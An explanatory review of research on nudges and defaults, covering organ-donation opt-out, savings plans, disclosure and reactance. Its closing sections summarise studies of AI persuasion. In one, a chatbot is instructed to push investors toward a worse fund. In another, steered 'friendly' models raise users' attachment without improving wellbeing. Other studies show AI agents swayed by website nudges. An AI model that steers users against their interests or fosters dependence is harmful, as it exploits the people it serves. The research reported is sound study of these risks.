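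Credit card nudges can also have offsetting effects. Paolina Medina found that reminding people to pay their card bills increased the bank overdraft fees they paid. Benedict Guttman-Kenney and co-authors tested a card website that made it harder to see the option of automatically paying only the minimum each month. Customers offset the gain by changing their behaviour in other ways, so debt did not fall. The reminders would have looked successful if only missed card payments had been measured, as would the website change if only sign-ups for automatic payments had been.

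### Organ donors on paper and in hospital

The most famous default effect comes from organ donation. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent rates in 11 European countries. In the four with an opt-in system, about 15% of people had agreed to donate their organs after death. In the seven with an opt-out system, an average of 98% counted as consenting because they had not registered an objection.

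That gap amounts to about 830,000 people in every million, but very few people die in circumstances that allow donation. Most countries with good records have tens of deceased donors per million people each year, so nearly all of those 830,000 will never face the question in a hospital. The default affects the number of donations only if it changes what happens to the few who do.

Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, tracked the number of deceased donors in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each switched to opt-out. The odds of donation were already rising by about 2.7% a year, and the switch did not add to this. Its estimated effect was a 1.7% fall in the odds, with a 95% credible interval from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise, and there was no sign that it led to a gradual increase in the following years.

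Dallacker and colleagues could use only five of the 39 countries with opt-out laws, mainly because many of the others had switched before reliable records began. They also did not compare the five with countries that kept opt-in, so their result depends on whether they correctly estimated each country's trend before the switch.

The law may do so little partly because families often have the final say. In Chile, Sweden and Wales, doctors need the consent of the next of kin. The default then matters only when neither the dead person nor the relatives have expressed a wish. Dallacker and colleagues cite a calculation by Molina-Pérez, Rodríguez-Arias and Delgado that switching to opt-out would increase organ recovery by no more than 5% where doctors respect the family's wishes.

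An opt-out system can even make the family's decision harder. A husband whose wife signed a donor card knows what she wanted, but if she merely never objected, he can't tell whether she agreed or had never thought about it. In experiments, people treat presumed consent as weaker evidence of a person's wishes, and unsure relatives are more likely to refuse donation.

Besides consent, hospitals need trained staff and a way to match organs with patients. Spain, which has the world's highest donation rate, adopted an opt-out system in 1979, but its rate did not start rising until ten years later. Researchers credit the rise to other changes, including training programmes and a national network of transplant coordinators.

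### Fewer living donors

Living people can also donate a kidney or part of a liver. In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) counted both living and deceased donors. They compared six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in between 2000 and 2023. Before the switch, the six averaged 16.7 deceased and 15.6 living donors per million people each year. The table shows the estimated changes per million, with an asterisk marking those unlikely to be due to chance.

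| Country (year of switch) | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina (2005) | +5.2* | −4.9 |
| Wales (2015) | +4.9* | −3.6 |
| Netherlands (2020) | +1.6 | −2.2* |
| Scotland (2021) | −0.6 | −5.6* |
| Slovakia (2005) | −0.7 | −3.8 |
| England (2020) | −3.3* | −7.4* |
| Average | +1.2 | −4.6* |

On average, the number of deceased donors rose by 7%, which is not statistically significant, and the number of living donors fell by a statistically significant 29%. A deceased donor typically provides 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys, so 1.2 extra deceased donors per million people would supply about two kidneys. If each missing living donor would have given a kidney, the loss would be 4.6 kidneys per million people. Kidneys from living donors also tend to give patients longer and better lives. But deceased donors can supply organs that living people cannot, such as hearts, and the estimated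 change in the total number of donors could be due to chance.

Argentina and Wales do show clear gains in deceased donors. Both were among the five countries in Dallacker and colleagues' study, which estimated a single average effect and so could have missed gains in two of them. Earlier comparisons also gave conflicting results. Dallacker and colleagues cite one by Shepherd, O'Carroll and Ferguson, who found that opt-out might raise deceased donation while lowering living donation. Arshad, Anderson and Sharif later compared the mostly rich countries of the OECD and found fewer living donors under opt-out but no significant difference in deceased donors. Opt-out may well help in some countries, perhaps where hospitals and public campaigns support it, but there is little evidence that it reliably does so by itself.

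The headline figure makes the fall in living donors look more certain than it is. The fall is statistically significant in only three individual countries, and all three switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic disrupted transplants everywhere but more in some countries than in others. Güntürkün and colleagues report that the results point the same way when 2020 to 2023 are excluded. But the result then depends on Slovakia, Argentina and Wales, and each of their estimates is compatible with no change.

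The researchers' explanation is that people under opt-out think there are already enough organs. They asked 1,721 Germans and Austrians to imagine living in a country with either opt-in or opt-out, and with either 15% or 85% of people registered as donors. Compared with opt-in and 15% registration, opt-out and 85% registration lowered people's willingness to donate to a friend, acquaintance or distant relative by about 0.27 points on a seven-point scale. It also made them less willing to donate to a stranger, but did not affect their willingness to donate to close family.

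This can probably explain only part of a 29% fall. Güntürkün and colleagues note that altruistic donations made up about 10% of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019–20. Even if all of those donors had stopped, the total would have dropped by only about a tenth. Either the official category leaves out many donations to friends and distant relatives, or something else reduced donations within families.

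### People's own aims and the rules around them

When a changed choice affects the outcome less than expected, it is only sometimes reasonable to conclude that people wanted something else and went back to it.

At the nine firms, the estimated gain in saving fell by about two percentage points of pay. Roughly 0.8 points of that drop came from employees' own decisions about how much to contribute. Earlier hires eventually joined without a default, and later hires turned down increases, which suggests that many people had a rough idea of how much they wanted to save and that the default mostly changed how soon they reached that amount.

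Another 0.4 points came from employer contributions that people lost by leaving too soon. This loss is very weak evidence of how much they wanted to save, since people change jobs for many other reasons. An employer could prevent it by letting staff keep the contributions from the first day, as three of the nine firms did.

The remaining 0.8 points, from withdrawals, are harder to classify. Employers could force out balances under $1,000, but someone with $3,000 could have kept it in a retirement account. On average, such people took about half in cash, usually paying a 10% tax penalty on top of income tax. They may have needed the money, never wanted to save it, or been present-biased. Choi and three co-authors have a model in which the impatience that stops people joining a plan also makes them spend the savings once they can. If so, a withdrawal is no better evidence of what people want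 on reflection than their original failure to join.

Stricter rules would stop some of these offsets, but probably not all. In Denmark, Raj Chetty and co-authors estimated that people undid about 30% of an increase in compulsory pension saving by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more, so about 70% of the increase remained.

Some limits on organ donation, such as a family's veto and a shortage of transplant coordinators, do not come from the donor's preferences. By contrast, a person who decides not to give a kidney to a stranger because she thinks there are enough already is making her own choice, but she may care as much as ever about patients getting transplants and be mistaken about how many organs there are.

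If so, correcting the belief should bring some donors back. In an experiment with 1,582 Germans, mentioning the organ shortage raised willingness to donate to a stranger by 0.23 points on the seven-point scale. In another experiment, Güntürkün and colleagues told some of 1,225 Swiss participants that their country's planned switch to opt-out would not end the shortage. This made them less likely to think the supply would be sufficient, but they were no more willing to donate than people who had read a standard description of the policy.

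## Disclosure, resistance and backfire

People may offset a nudge without objecting to it, as some would-be kidney donors may have done under opt-out, but they may also go against it because they resent it. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966 to describe the resistance people feel when they think somebody is threatening their freedom to choose. It may lead them to refuse an option they would happily have picked if nobody had pushed it.

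Nudges can fail for different reasons that look the same from outside. Suppose an employer enrols its staff in a savings plan automatically and many opt out. Some may resent the pressure. Others may distrust the employer because they suspect it earns fees from the plan, and a friendly recommendation would arouse the same suspicion. Still others may be indifferent to the nudge and do what they would have done anyway. A nudge can also misfire when nobody objects to it, as the prescheduled colonoscopy appointments may have done.

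The number of people who leave doesn't show which of these happened. Researchers can learn more by telling people about the nudge, which should provoke reactance if anything does, and by varying who gains from it, which should mainly affect trust.

### Do nudges work best in the dark?

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) argued that nudges "work best in the dark". He gave the example of a school cafeteria that puts healthy snacks first in the line because students tend to take what they reach first. Bovens expected the order to have less effect if a billboard beside the food explained this. If he is right, a nudge weakens as people learn more about it at the moment of choosing, and governments would have to trade openness against results.

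As a compromise, Bovens proposes that each nudge be visible in principle, so that a watchful person could spot it and object. Subliminal images fail that test because nobody can notice them without special equipment. A general announcement that the government uses such images would not help, since people still couldn't tell when they were seeing one.

He expected disclosure to matter because people correct themselves when they notice an inconsistency. But in another of his examples, the correction could go either way. A car buyer adds an expensive radio that she would never go back and buy the next day. Once somebody points this out, she may refuse the radio or decide that she ought to be willing to buy it the next day too. Likewise, an employee who learns that a default has pulled her towards saving still has to work out what she would have chosen without it.

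### What happens when researchers disclose a nudge

Bruns and colleagues combined 23 publications, with 15,855 participants, that compared nudges with and without a message disclosing them. Of the 117 effects, 55 concerned what people chose. On these, disclosed nudges did slightly better, by 0.12 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). With an effect of that size, if 60% of people would keep an undisclosed default, about 65% would keep a disclosed one. Disclosure had no clear effect on the other outcomes, such as whether people felt the nudge restricted their freedom.

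The improvement may not be real. Two corrections for small studies' tendency to report larger effects bring it to −0.09 and −0.04, neither clearly different from zero, while a selection model raises it to 0.40. In preregistered experiments it was only 0.04. Some of the disclosure messages also asked participants to help the researchers, so they may have persuaded people as well as informed them. Michaelsen's *Transparency and nudging* (2024) describes an experiment by Yavor Paunov and co-authors in which a disclosure message seemed to change behaviour more than the default did.

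When Bruns and colleagues limited the analysis to experiments that also had a group with no nudge, the advantage of disclosure disappeared, but disclosed nudges did not do significantly worse than undisclosed ones. The evidence that disclosure helps a nudge is therefore weak, but there is still no sign of the loss that Bovens predicted.

Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects (88%). Online experiments produced 102 of the effects, and only two come from field studies, both on food choices. Nine of the effects on choices come from information nudges. Their average was −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.06), so disclosure could weaken these nudges somewhat. Michaelsen reports that a social-norm message had less effect in one experiment when researchers disclosed it. Disclosure also weakened a default in a study by Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög, where the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus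 to charity fell from 62% to 50%.

Disclosure may also do little to make people more aware of the nudge. In several experiments that Michaelsen reviewed, about half of the participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. Many people notice a default without being told, as 71% of students did in a study by Dhingra and colleagues. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, however, disclosure raised the share of participants who noticed that the researchers had preselected an option from about a third to almost 60%.

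Suppose that noticing a default halves its effect on a person, and that disclosure raises the share of people who notice it from a third to 60%. The average effect would then fall from about 83% to 70% of what it would be if nobody noticed. That is a drop of only about a sixth, which an experiment with a few hundred people would probably miss. Awareness could therefore protect people more than these comparisons suggest.

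### A landlord who admits what he is doing

In *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Steffel, Williams and Pogacar tested disclosure by someone who stood to gain. They asked 817 adults online to imagine renting an apartment with 14 possible energy-saving upgrades, such as storm windows and low-flow toilets. For some participants the apartment came with all the upgrades and they could remove any of them, while for others it came with none and they could add them.

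The landlord explained why he wanted tenants to choose the upgrades. In one version he hoped to help the environment, and in the other he hoped to get a tax break and make some money for himself. He also disclosed the default, starting with "I want to be honest with you". He told the opt-out group that research suggests people are more likely to choose upgrades in that format, and that he had used it to nudge them towards the more expensive option. He told the opt-in group that their format made upgrades less likely and that he was not nudging them. Half of the participants read the disclosure before choosing and half afterwards.

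Tenants took an average of 11.2 upgrades under opt-out and 5.5 under opt-in. Reading the disclosure first did not shrink that gap, even when the landlord wanted the money for himself. Tenants did take about one fewer upgrade when he wanted a tax break (7.9 against 8.9), though, whichever default he had set.

In a similar experiment with 779 people, Steffel and colleagues offered some participants luxury upgrades, which people thought did more for the landlord than for society. Disclosure cut the average number chosen from 6.1 to 4.9, but again it did not weaken the effect of the default. Tenants took 7.2 luxury upgrades under opt-out and 3.8 under opt-in. If the two effects add up, a landlord who uses opt-out and admits it would lose some sales to distrust but still sell about 6.6 upgrades, compared with about 4.4 for one who uses opt-in and says nothing.

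In the first experiment, tenants who heard about the default before choosing also rated his conduct as more ethical than those who heard afterwards (5.0 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale) and were more willing to deal with him again.

These tenants paid no real rent, but the researchers also ran a field test with real choices. At a university, they offered 209 people free hot chocolate, with or without whipped cream by default. One sign stated the default, and some people also saw a second sign. It said that the default was meant to encourage a more indulgent choice (or a healthier one, if the default was no cream) and that people tend to stick with defaults. Without the second sign, 100% took cream when it was the default and 6% when it was not. With the second sign, the figures were 90% and 2%. However, few people care much about whipped cream, so a default can easily sway their choice.

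### A later choice without the default

End-of-life care matters much more to people. In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers, whose average age was about 50, to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that tells doctors which treatments a person wants if she becomes too ill to say. The researchers had already ticked the boxes for prolonging life on some forms and the boxes for comfort on others.

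The disclosure explained what a default is and told participants that the researchers had divided them into two groups, whose forms had opposite boxes ticked. It added that anyone who wanted a different option could tick and initial it. After reading this, participants had little reason to take the ticked boxes for medical advice. Some read the disclosure before filling in the form and others read it afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with no boxes ticked.

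The table shows the share who chose comfort over life-prolonging treatment, averaged across five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

| | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, before any disclosure | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, after disclosure | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, disclosure between the two | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |
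| Second form, disclosure before the first | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 points |

Disclosure may have weakened the default, but each group had at most about 250 people, so the seven-point drop could well be due to chance.

Most nudge trials do not include a neutral question like the second form. Among people who learned about the default between the two forms, about two-thirds of the gap remained when they chose again, although they knew that the first set of ticks was arbitrary. They may have wanted to be consistent, or, as Loewenstein and colleagues suggest, the default may have changed how they thought about the choice. The second form came straight after the first, so the result does not show that the change would have lasted.

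### When people already know what they want

The same form also asked about the overall goal of care, but the default had no detectable effect on that choice. Between 78% and 82% of people chose comfort whichever box the researchers had ticked. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these highly educated participants had already made up their minds about the goal, though evidently not about each treatment. This fits Denise de Ridder and co-authors' idea of "nudgeability", which holds that a person's existing preferences affect how open she is to a nudge.

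People facing the real decision are not necessarily harder to sway. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned 132 seriously ill patients to real directives with comfort care already ticked, life-extending care already ticked, or neither. The default had a large effect on the overall goals patients chose. High stakes do not seem to stop defaults from influencing people without a firm preference.

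Learning about an unwanted default can also prompt people to act. Chew (2023) found that people who learned of a default for end-of-life care that went against their preference were more interested in finding out how to record their own wishes than people who had no default. Measured reactance appeared to explain the difference. The result comes from 343 people and only just reached statistical significance.

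### Rejecting a default because the government set it

The clearest sign of reactance comes from *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2018). In the study, 1,117 students in Germany, Israel and the United States imagined a job with a savings account that paid attractive interest but locked the money up for ten years. Some students could choose to have 8% of their salary put into the account each month unless they cancelled. Others learned that the government had required employers to enrol them in the same arrangement, and that they could opt out. Some of this second group gave their opinion of the policy before saying what they would do.

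| | Would join by choice | Would stay in the government's default | Would stay, after giving an opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 74% | 55% | 42% |
| Israel | 79% | 68% | 70% |
| United States | 78% | 65% | 60% |

Defaults usually raise participation, but this one lowered it by 9 to 32 percentage points. Some students apparently turned down an arrangement they would have chosen for themselves.

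Arad and Rubinstein say this may be reactance. Distrust could also explain it, if students suspected a catch in any account the government had to push. Neither effort nor delay kept students in the default, because opting out took one answer on a screen and they couldn't put it off. Real savers seem much less defiant. By 2016, nearly all new savers in the Swedish state pension were staying in the government's default, though many of them had probably never thought about it and so would be unlikely to resent it.

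### Approval of nudges and of the people behind them

Most people say they approve of nudges. Sunstein, in *Do People Like Nudges?* (2016), surveyed a representative sample of Americans and found majority support for a set of popular nudges, and Bruns and colleagues report solid majorities in Europe. Arad and Rubinstein found more opposition. Among the students they surveyed, 28% in Israel, 42% in the United States and 53% in Germany had a negative view of the government automatically enrolling people in a savings plan. Of the American students who said they would choose to join the plan, 42% still disliked the idea of the government enrolling people.

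Many people objected to the method rather than the aim. Almost everyone agreed that people should eat less unhealthy food, for example. But when Arad and Rubinstein described background music that would steer diners in workplace cafeterias towards healthier food without their awareness, 55% to 67% preferred green labels on the food, even if the labels worked less well. In all three countries, people who worried about manipulation were more likely to disapprove, as were those who feared that the government would go on to use such methods for more disputed purposes.

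Who does the nudging also matters. Students in Israel and the United States objected less to the music when an employer chose it, but German students did not object less. In other American research, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers found that support for a nudge depended largely on the party of the politician behind it and on whether its goal was liberal or conservative.

Political disapproval does not necessarily make a nudge backfire. The vaccine text reminder at UCLA Health had little or no effect on patients in Republican-leaning counties, which could reflect indifference. Reactance would have lowered vaccinations among people who got the text.

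### Whether awareness protects people

Awareness alone seems to protect people only a little from defaults. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, notes that some defenders of nudging require a nudge to be easy to resist. The landlord's default met that condition, since tenants could refuse any upgrade. Many of them knew how the default worked and what he stood to gain, yet it affected them no less.

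Steffel and colleagues think people want to resist but don't know how. A default leads them to think first of reasons to keep it, as Dinner and colleagues found with light bulbs, and a warning does not supply reasons to reject it. So the researchers gave all the tenants the disclosure but also asked some to write down, for each upgrade, why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version. The default made a difference of 4.4 upgrades among tenants who only read the disclosure and 2.4 among those who also wrote notes.

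About 400 people finished the version without notes, but only about 280 finished the version with them. Some may have quit because of the writing, and those who stayed might have cared more about the choice. A follow-up experiment with 390 people largely avoids this problem because everyone wrote notes, either before or after choosing. The default made a difference of 2.0 upgrades among those who wrote first and 3.5 among those who wrote afterwards.

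Extra time did not have the same benefit. When the researchers made some tenants wait at least a minute before choosing, the default affected them as much as it affected the others. Extra time did weaken defaults in White and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because people used it to compare the options. A landlord who profits from the default has good reason to disclose it, since tenants then think better of him, but little reason to ask them for notes.

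## What experiments on steering by AI have measured

Like that landlord, a bank that offers its customers an AI adviser may profit from what they choose and may lose little by admitting it. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested how far a chatbot could steer people when one option was certain to pay less than the other.

### A chatbot that recommends the worse fund

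In this online experiment from spring 2026, each investor had 100 units of play money to save in each of six periods, and the researchers paid out her final balance in real money. She first decided how much to put into an index fund, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value, and the other took 6 units and 3%.

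Suppose she puts in 40 units a period. After fees, the first provider leaves

(40 − 2) × 0.91 = 34.6

units of each payment, and the second leaves

(40 − 6) × 0.97 = 33.0.

Movements in the index multiply both figures by the same factor, so the first provider pays more whatever the market does. But the second always pays more to anyone who invests 67 units or more. Each investor therefore had a right answer, though not an obvious one. Of 300 people who chose without advice, 64% chose correctly.

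Another 1,800 investors got advice before choosing a provider. Some chatted with a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers randomly selected which provider the chatbot had to promote and let it choose its own arguments. Some of these investors knew only that the adviser was an AI. Others also learned that it came from their bank, and that the participant playing the bank might earn a bonus from their choice. The remaining investors chatted with another participant, who had to promote a provider and earned £2.50 if the investor chose it.

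The table shows the share of investors who chose the better provider.

| Adviser | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |

Compared with no advice, the chatbot with no stated interest raised the share of right answers by 24 percentage points or cut it by 29, depending on its instructions. Those effects equal a Cohen's d of about 0.75 and 0.67. The average default has a similar effect (0.68), while the average letter from the American nudge units has a much smaller one (about 0.05).

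Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. The investors did not learn which provider would earn the bank its bonus, so they knew less than the landlord's tenants. But Greubel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Salvi and co-authors in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. Disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly weaken that effect.

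The human advisers had no special training, so the researchers also recruited 200 people who said they worked as financial advisers. They had more influence than the other participants but less than the chatbot. The chatbot and the humans used similar arguments and exchanged about the same number of messages, though the chatbot's tended to be longer. GPT-5 mini rated every conversation for persuasiveness, and its ratings accounted for a considerable share of the chatbot's lead. This is weak evidence, because the same model had given the advice and may rate its own style highly.

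Investors had little reason to check what they heard, because under the experiment's rules the wrong choice cost someone who invested 40 units a period about four and a half pence on average. A person choosing a real pension has far more at stake, but many Swedish savers still went years without examining their funds.

The chatbot changed these investors' beliefs about which provider would give them more money. It almost certainly did not change what they wanted, since they presumably preferred more money to less both before and after the conversation.

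### AI against human persuaders

The chatbot's lead over human advisers does not appear in every comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The models, which are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were more persuasive than people by an average of 0.02 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that AI and people persuade about equally well, but it doesn't measure how much either changes minds compared with no message at all.

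The estimates varied a lot around the average, and about 76% of that variation was beyond what chance would produce. The reviewers found that the model, the subject and the format together explained most of the differences between studies, but a formula with that many variables can fit 12 estimates well by luck.

Most of these studies also tested models now well out of date. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven estimates are for a single message rather than a conversation. Only one measured behavior, which was whether people followed advice in a quiz, and the rest measured attitudes or intentions.

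Later experiments favour AI more clearly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes research in which models were more persuasive than political consultants and people who were paid if they succeeded. A follow-up from June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gives its main result in its title. Text probably suits the AI better than the expert, because the expert can't use voice or facial expressions and types much more slowly.

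AI chatbots seem to persuade people in large part by presenting facts. In large experiments on political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that filling replies with factual claims increased a chatbot's persuasiveness more than using a bigger model or tailoring the replies to the reader. Lin and co-authors, in *Nature*, similarly found that AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

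By Hansen's definition, that makes these conversations persuasion, not nudging. But a chatbot instructed to promote one side also chooses which facts to present. Investors in the fund experiment heard about real fees, and two-thirds of those whose chatbot favoured the worse provider chose it.

The evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compares two earlier results. Hackenburg's team gave models people's demographic details or starting opinions, and either instructed or trained the models to use them. Neither approach made the messages much more persuasive. Matz and co-authors had ChatGPT match messages to people's personalities or political outlook, in areas such as marketing and health. People found the matched messages more persuasive and were willing to pay or donate more. The two teams used different topics and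 measures, so tailoring may help to sell a product but do little to change a political opinion.

### Messages written for one reader

In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much electricity and hot water students used, whereas persuasion experiments mostly record what people say. They enrolled 233 students living in university dormitories in Beijing and collected four weeks of baseline readings. For the next five weeks, ending in January 2025, a chatbot sent each student a weekly report on their usage.

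One group had to open a link to read the report as text. A second group got the same report as a picture. The third got the picture and suggestions that a model from OpenAI's o1 family, now long superseded, wrote for each student. The model used the student's survey answers, recent readings and replies to earlier messages. It might suggest a slightly shorter shower, describe when in her routine she could turn the water off, and express the saving in everyday terms.

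The table shows how much less each group used than before the reports began.

| | Text report | Picture report | Picture report and AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 14.1% | 16.0% | 32.4% |
| Hot water | 4.3% | 11.5% | 14.1% |

The students with AI suggestions used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room per day than those with text reports, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. The AI group also used less hot water than the text group, but chance could explain that difference, and the AI group used almost as much hot water as the picture group.

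A gain of 18 percentage points in electricity saved is very large for this field. Opower's letters cut American households' electricity use by about 2%. The setting may explain some of the difference, since a student with a few appliances can cut her use by a third more easily than a family can. But the students also copied the readings from the university's website themselves, and the electricity analysis left out 64 of the 233 students because too many of their entries were missing or implausible. Li and colleagues found inconsistencies in under 1% of the electricity entries they could cross-check, and their result held in several tests for selective dropout.

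A more basic problem is that the trial had no fourth group in which everyone got the same generic tips. It compared a usage report alone with a usage report plus tailored advice, so it can't show whether the tailoring helped or whether any practical advice would have worked as well.

The lead in electricity savings reached 18 points by the second week and stayed there until the messages stopped. Three months later, students reported little backsliding, but the researchers no longer had readings to check this. The predicted savings were larger among students who already cared more about the environment, just as the flu reminders worked mainly on people who had been vaccinated before.

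Maksimenko, Xin and colleagues used language models to design nudges for air travellers in *Large Language Models Enable Design of Personalized Nudges across Cultures* (2025). The nudges were decoys, extra options that few people want but that make another option look better. For example, an airline might offer to offset a flight's emissions for $20. If it also offers to offset half of them for $19, the first offer looks like a bargain. The models fitted the decoy to each traveller's profile and country.

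In a survey of 3,495 people in five countries, the share who chose to offset was 3% to 7% higher with tailored decoys than with a uniform design in Germany, Singapore and the United States. Tailoring had no such effect in China or India. Respondents only stated their choices in a survey, which is easier than paying for an offset at the end of a real booking. The two studies provide one fairly good piece of evidence that AI-written messages can change measured behaviour, but very little evidence about how much of that change comes from using information about the individual.

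### Days and weeks of conversation

A chatbot can also talk to the same person many times, or get her to persuade herself. Felix Chopra and co-authors tried the second approach with 2,719 social media users, according to New Economics Papers' *Nudge and Boosting* (2026). An AI interviewer had a control conversation with some participants and gave others unsolicited advice and information about cutting down on social media. With the rest, it used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that uses questions to lead people to state their own reasons for changing.

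All the approaches increased people's motivation to change, and the questions that focused on change worked best. More than two weeks later, participants still reported using social media less. But these were self-reports, and people who had explained in a conversation why they should cut down might have been embarrassed to admit that they had not.

Other effects have faded within weeks. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot strengthened people's intentions, but the gain had disappeared 45 days later, and no version of the chatbot led more people to say they had acted. Changes in factual belief may last longer, since someone who has learned that a claim is false doesn't need to keep making an effort. The well-known study *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* reports a lasting reduction in such beliefs.

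To study repeated contact, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a chatbot that remembered nothing from one day to the next. Others used one that was given summaries of their earlier conversations or a profile drawn from a long survey about their lives.

People clearly noticed the tailoring, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test at the end. On the first day, people with tailored chatbots were less inclined to take the advice. The researchers suggest this may be reactance to a machine that seems to know too much. That can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots with memory had nothing to remember yet. Their instructions to personalise must have put people off in some other way.

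In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot and more willing to follow its advice as the days passed. The study had no group with fewer sessions, and 108 people dropped out, so some of the rise might have come from familiarity with the questions. The conversations may also have affected how people felt about human advice. By the end of the week, participants in two of the three groups had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. The group whose chatbot used the survey profile showed no such drop for friends or experts.

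### Liking it less and wanting it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether AI can change what people want. The researchers took Llama-3.1-70B, an older model from Meta, and adjusted how prone it was to befriending the user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in those numbers that goes with warm, self-revealing replies, then added or subtracted multiples of it to make five versions of the model, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely friendly).

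In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. At no point did people find the friendly versions more helpful than the cold ones.

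People who used friendly versions of the AI felt an average of six points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and they grew more attached over the month. At the end of the month, their inclination to seek AI companionship in future was 5.8 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). Among another 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the version they used made no detectable difference to that inclination a month later.

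This is better evidence of a changed preference than most nudge trials provide, because everyone answered the same question about the future and the groups differed only in which version they had used. But the researchers measured a stated intention, and did so just as the daily conversations were ending. A second survey some months later, or a record of who went on to use a companion app, would show whether the change lasted.

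The change does not seem to have benefited people. A month of using friendly AI produced no detectable improvement in loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing. About 23% of participants came to want the conversations more while liking them less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person will develop this pattern.

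Attachment and the wish for future companionship were strongest at a friendliness setting of around +0.5 and weaker at +1, where people seem to have found the model off-putting. The researchers also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become friendlier over that period. The typical 2025 model was at about +0.28, which puts commercial chatbots closer to the setting that produced the strongest attachment than to +1.

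Giving the model a memory of earlier chats made little difference to how much people liked it or how they felt, although they saw it as slightly more of a friend. Personal information had also brought little benefit in Hackenburg's political conversations and the DeepMind trial. In these experiments, what the AI said and how often people talked to it mattered more than the information it had about them.

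### Nudging the agent instead of the user

All the experiments so far tested ways of influencing people. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act for someone, for instance by comparing products on a website and buying one. The website's designer can nudge the agent, and the user may never see the nudge.

Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, compared agents with people in a game that other researchers designed for humans. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden in a table, and she gives up a few points for each cell she uncovers, so she has to decide how much information is worth the points. The researchers then added nudges, such as marking one basket as the default.

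*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) covered 14 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 families. People accepted the default basket 88% of the time, while several models did so 99% to 100% of the time. When the game suggested a random basket early on, people took it 35% of the time and many models took it much more often. When it highlighted information of little value, 57% of people followed the highlight, compared with 83% to 100% for most models.

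The default is the least worrying of these nudges. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that people chose the same basket 51% of the time when nothing marked it as the default. The label added 37 percentage points for people and nearly 50 for some models. But the default was the basket with the most prizes, so it was often a sensible choice. The models that always took it earned about as much as people did, but an agent that follows nudges depends on the good intentions of whoever sets them.

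In a simulated online shop, a line of added text swayed some AI models more than it swayed people, and others less. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models and 30 people choose between pairs of similar products, one of which had an added line such as "This product is a best seller!" The line made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 points for GPT-5. Nine of the 17 models responded less than people did.

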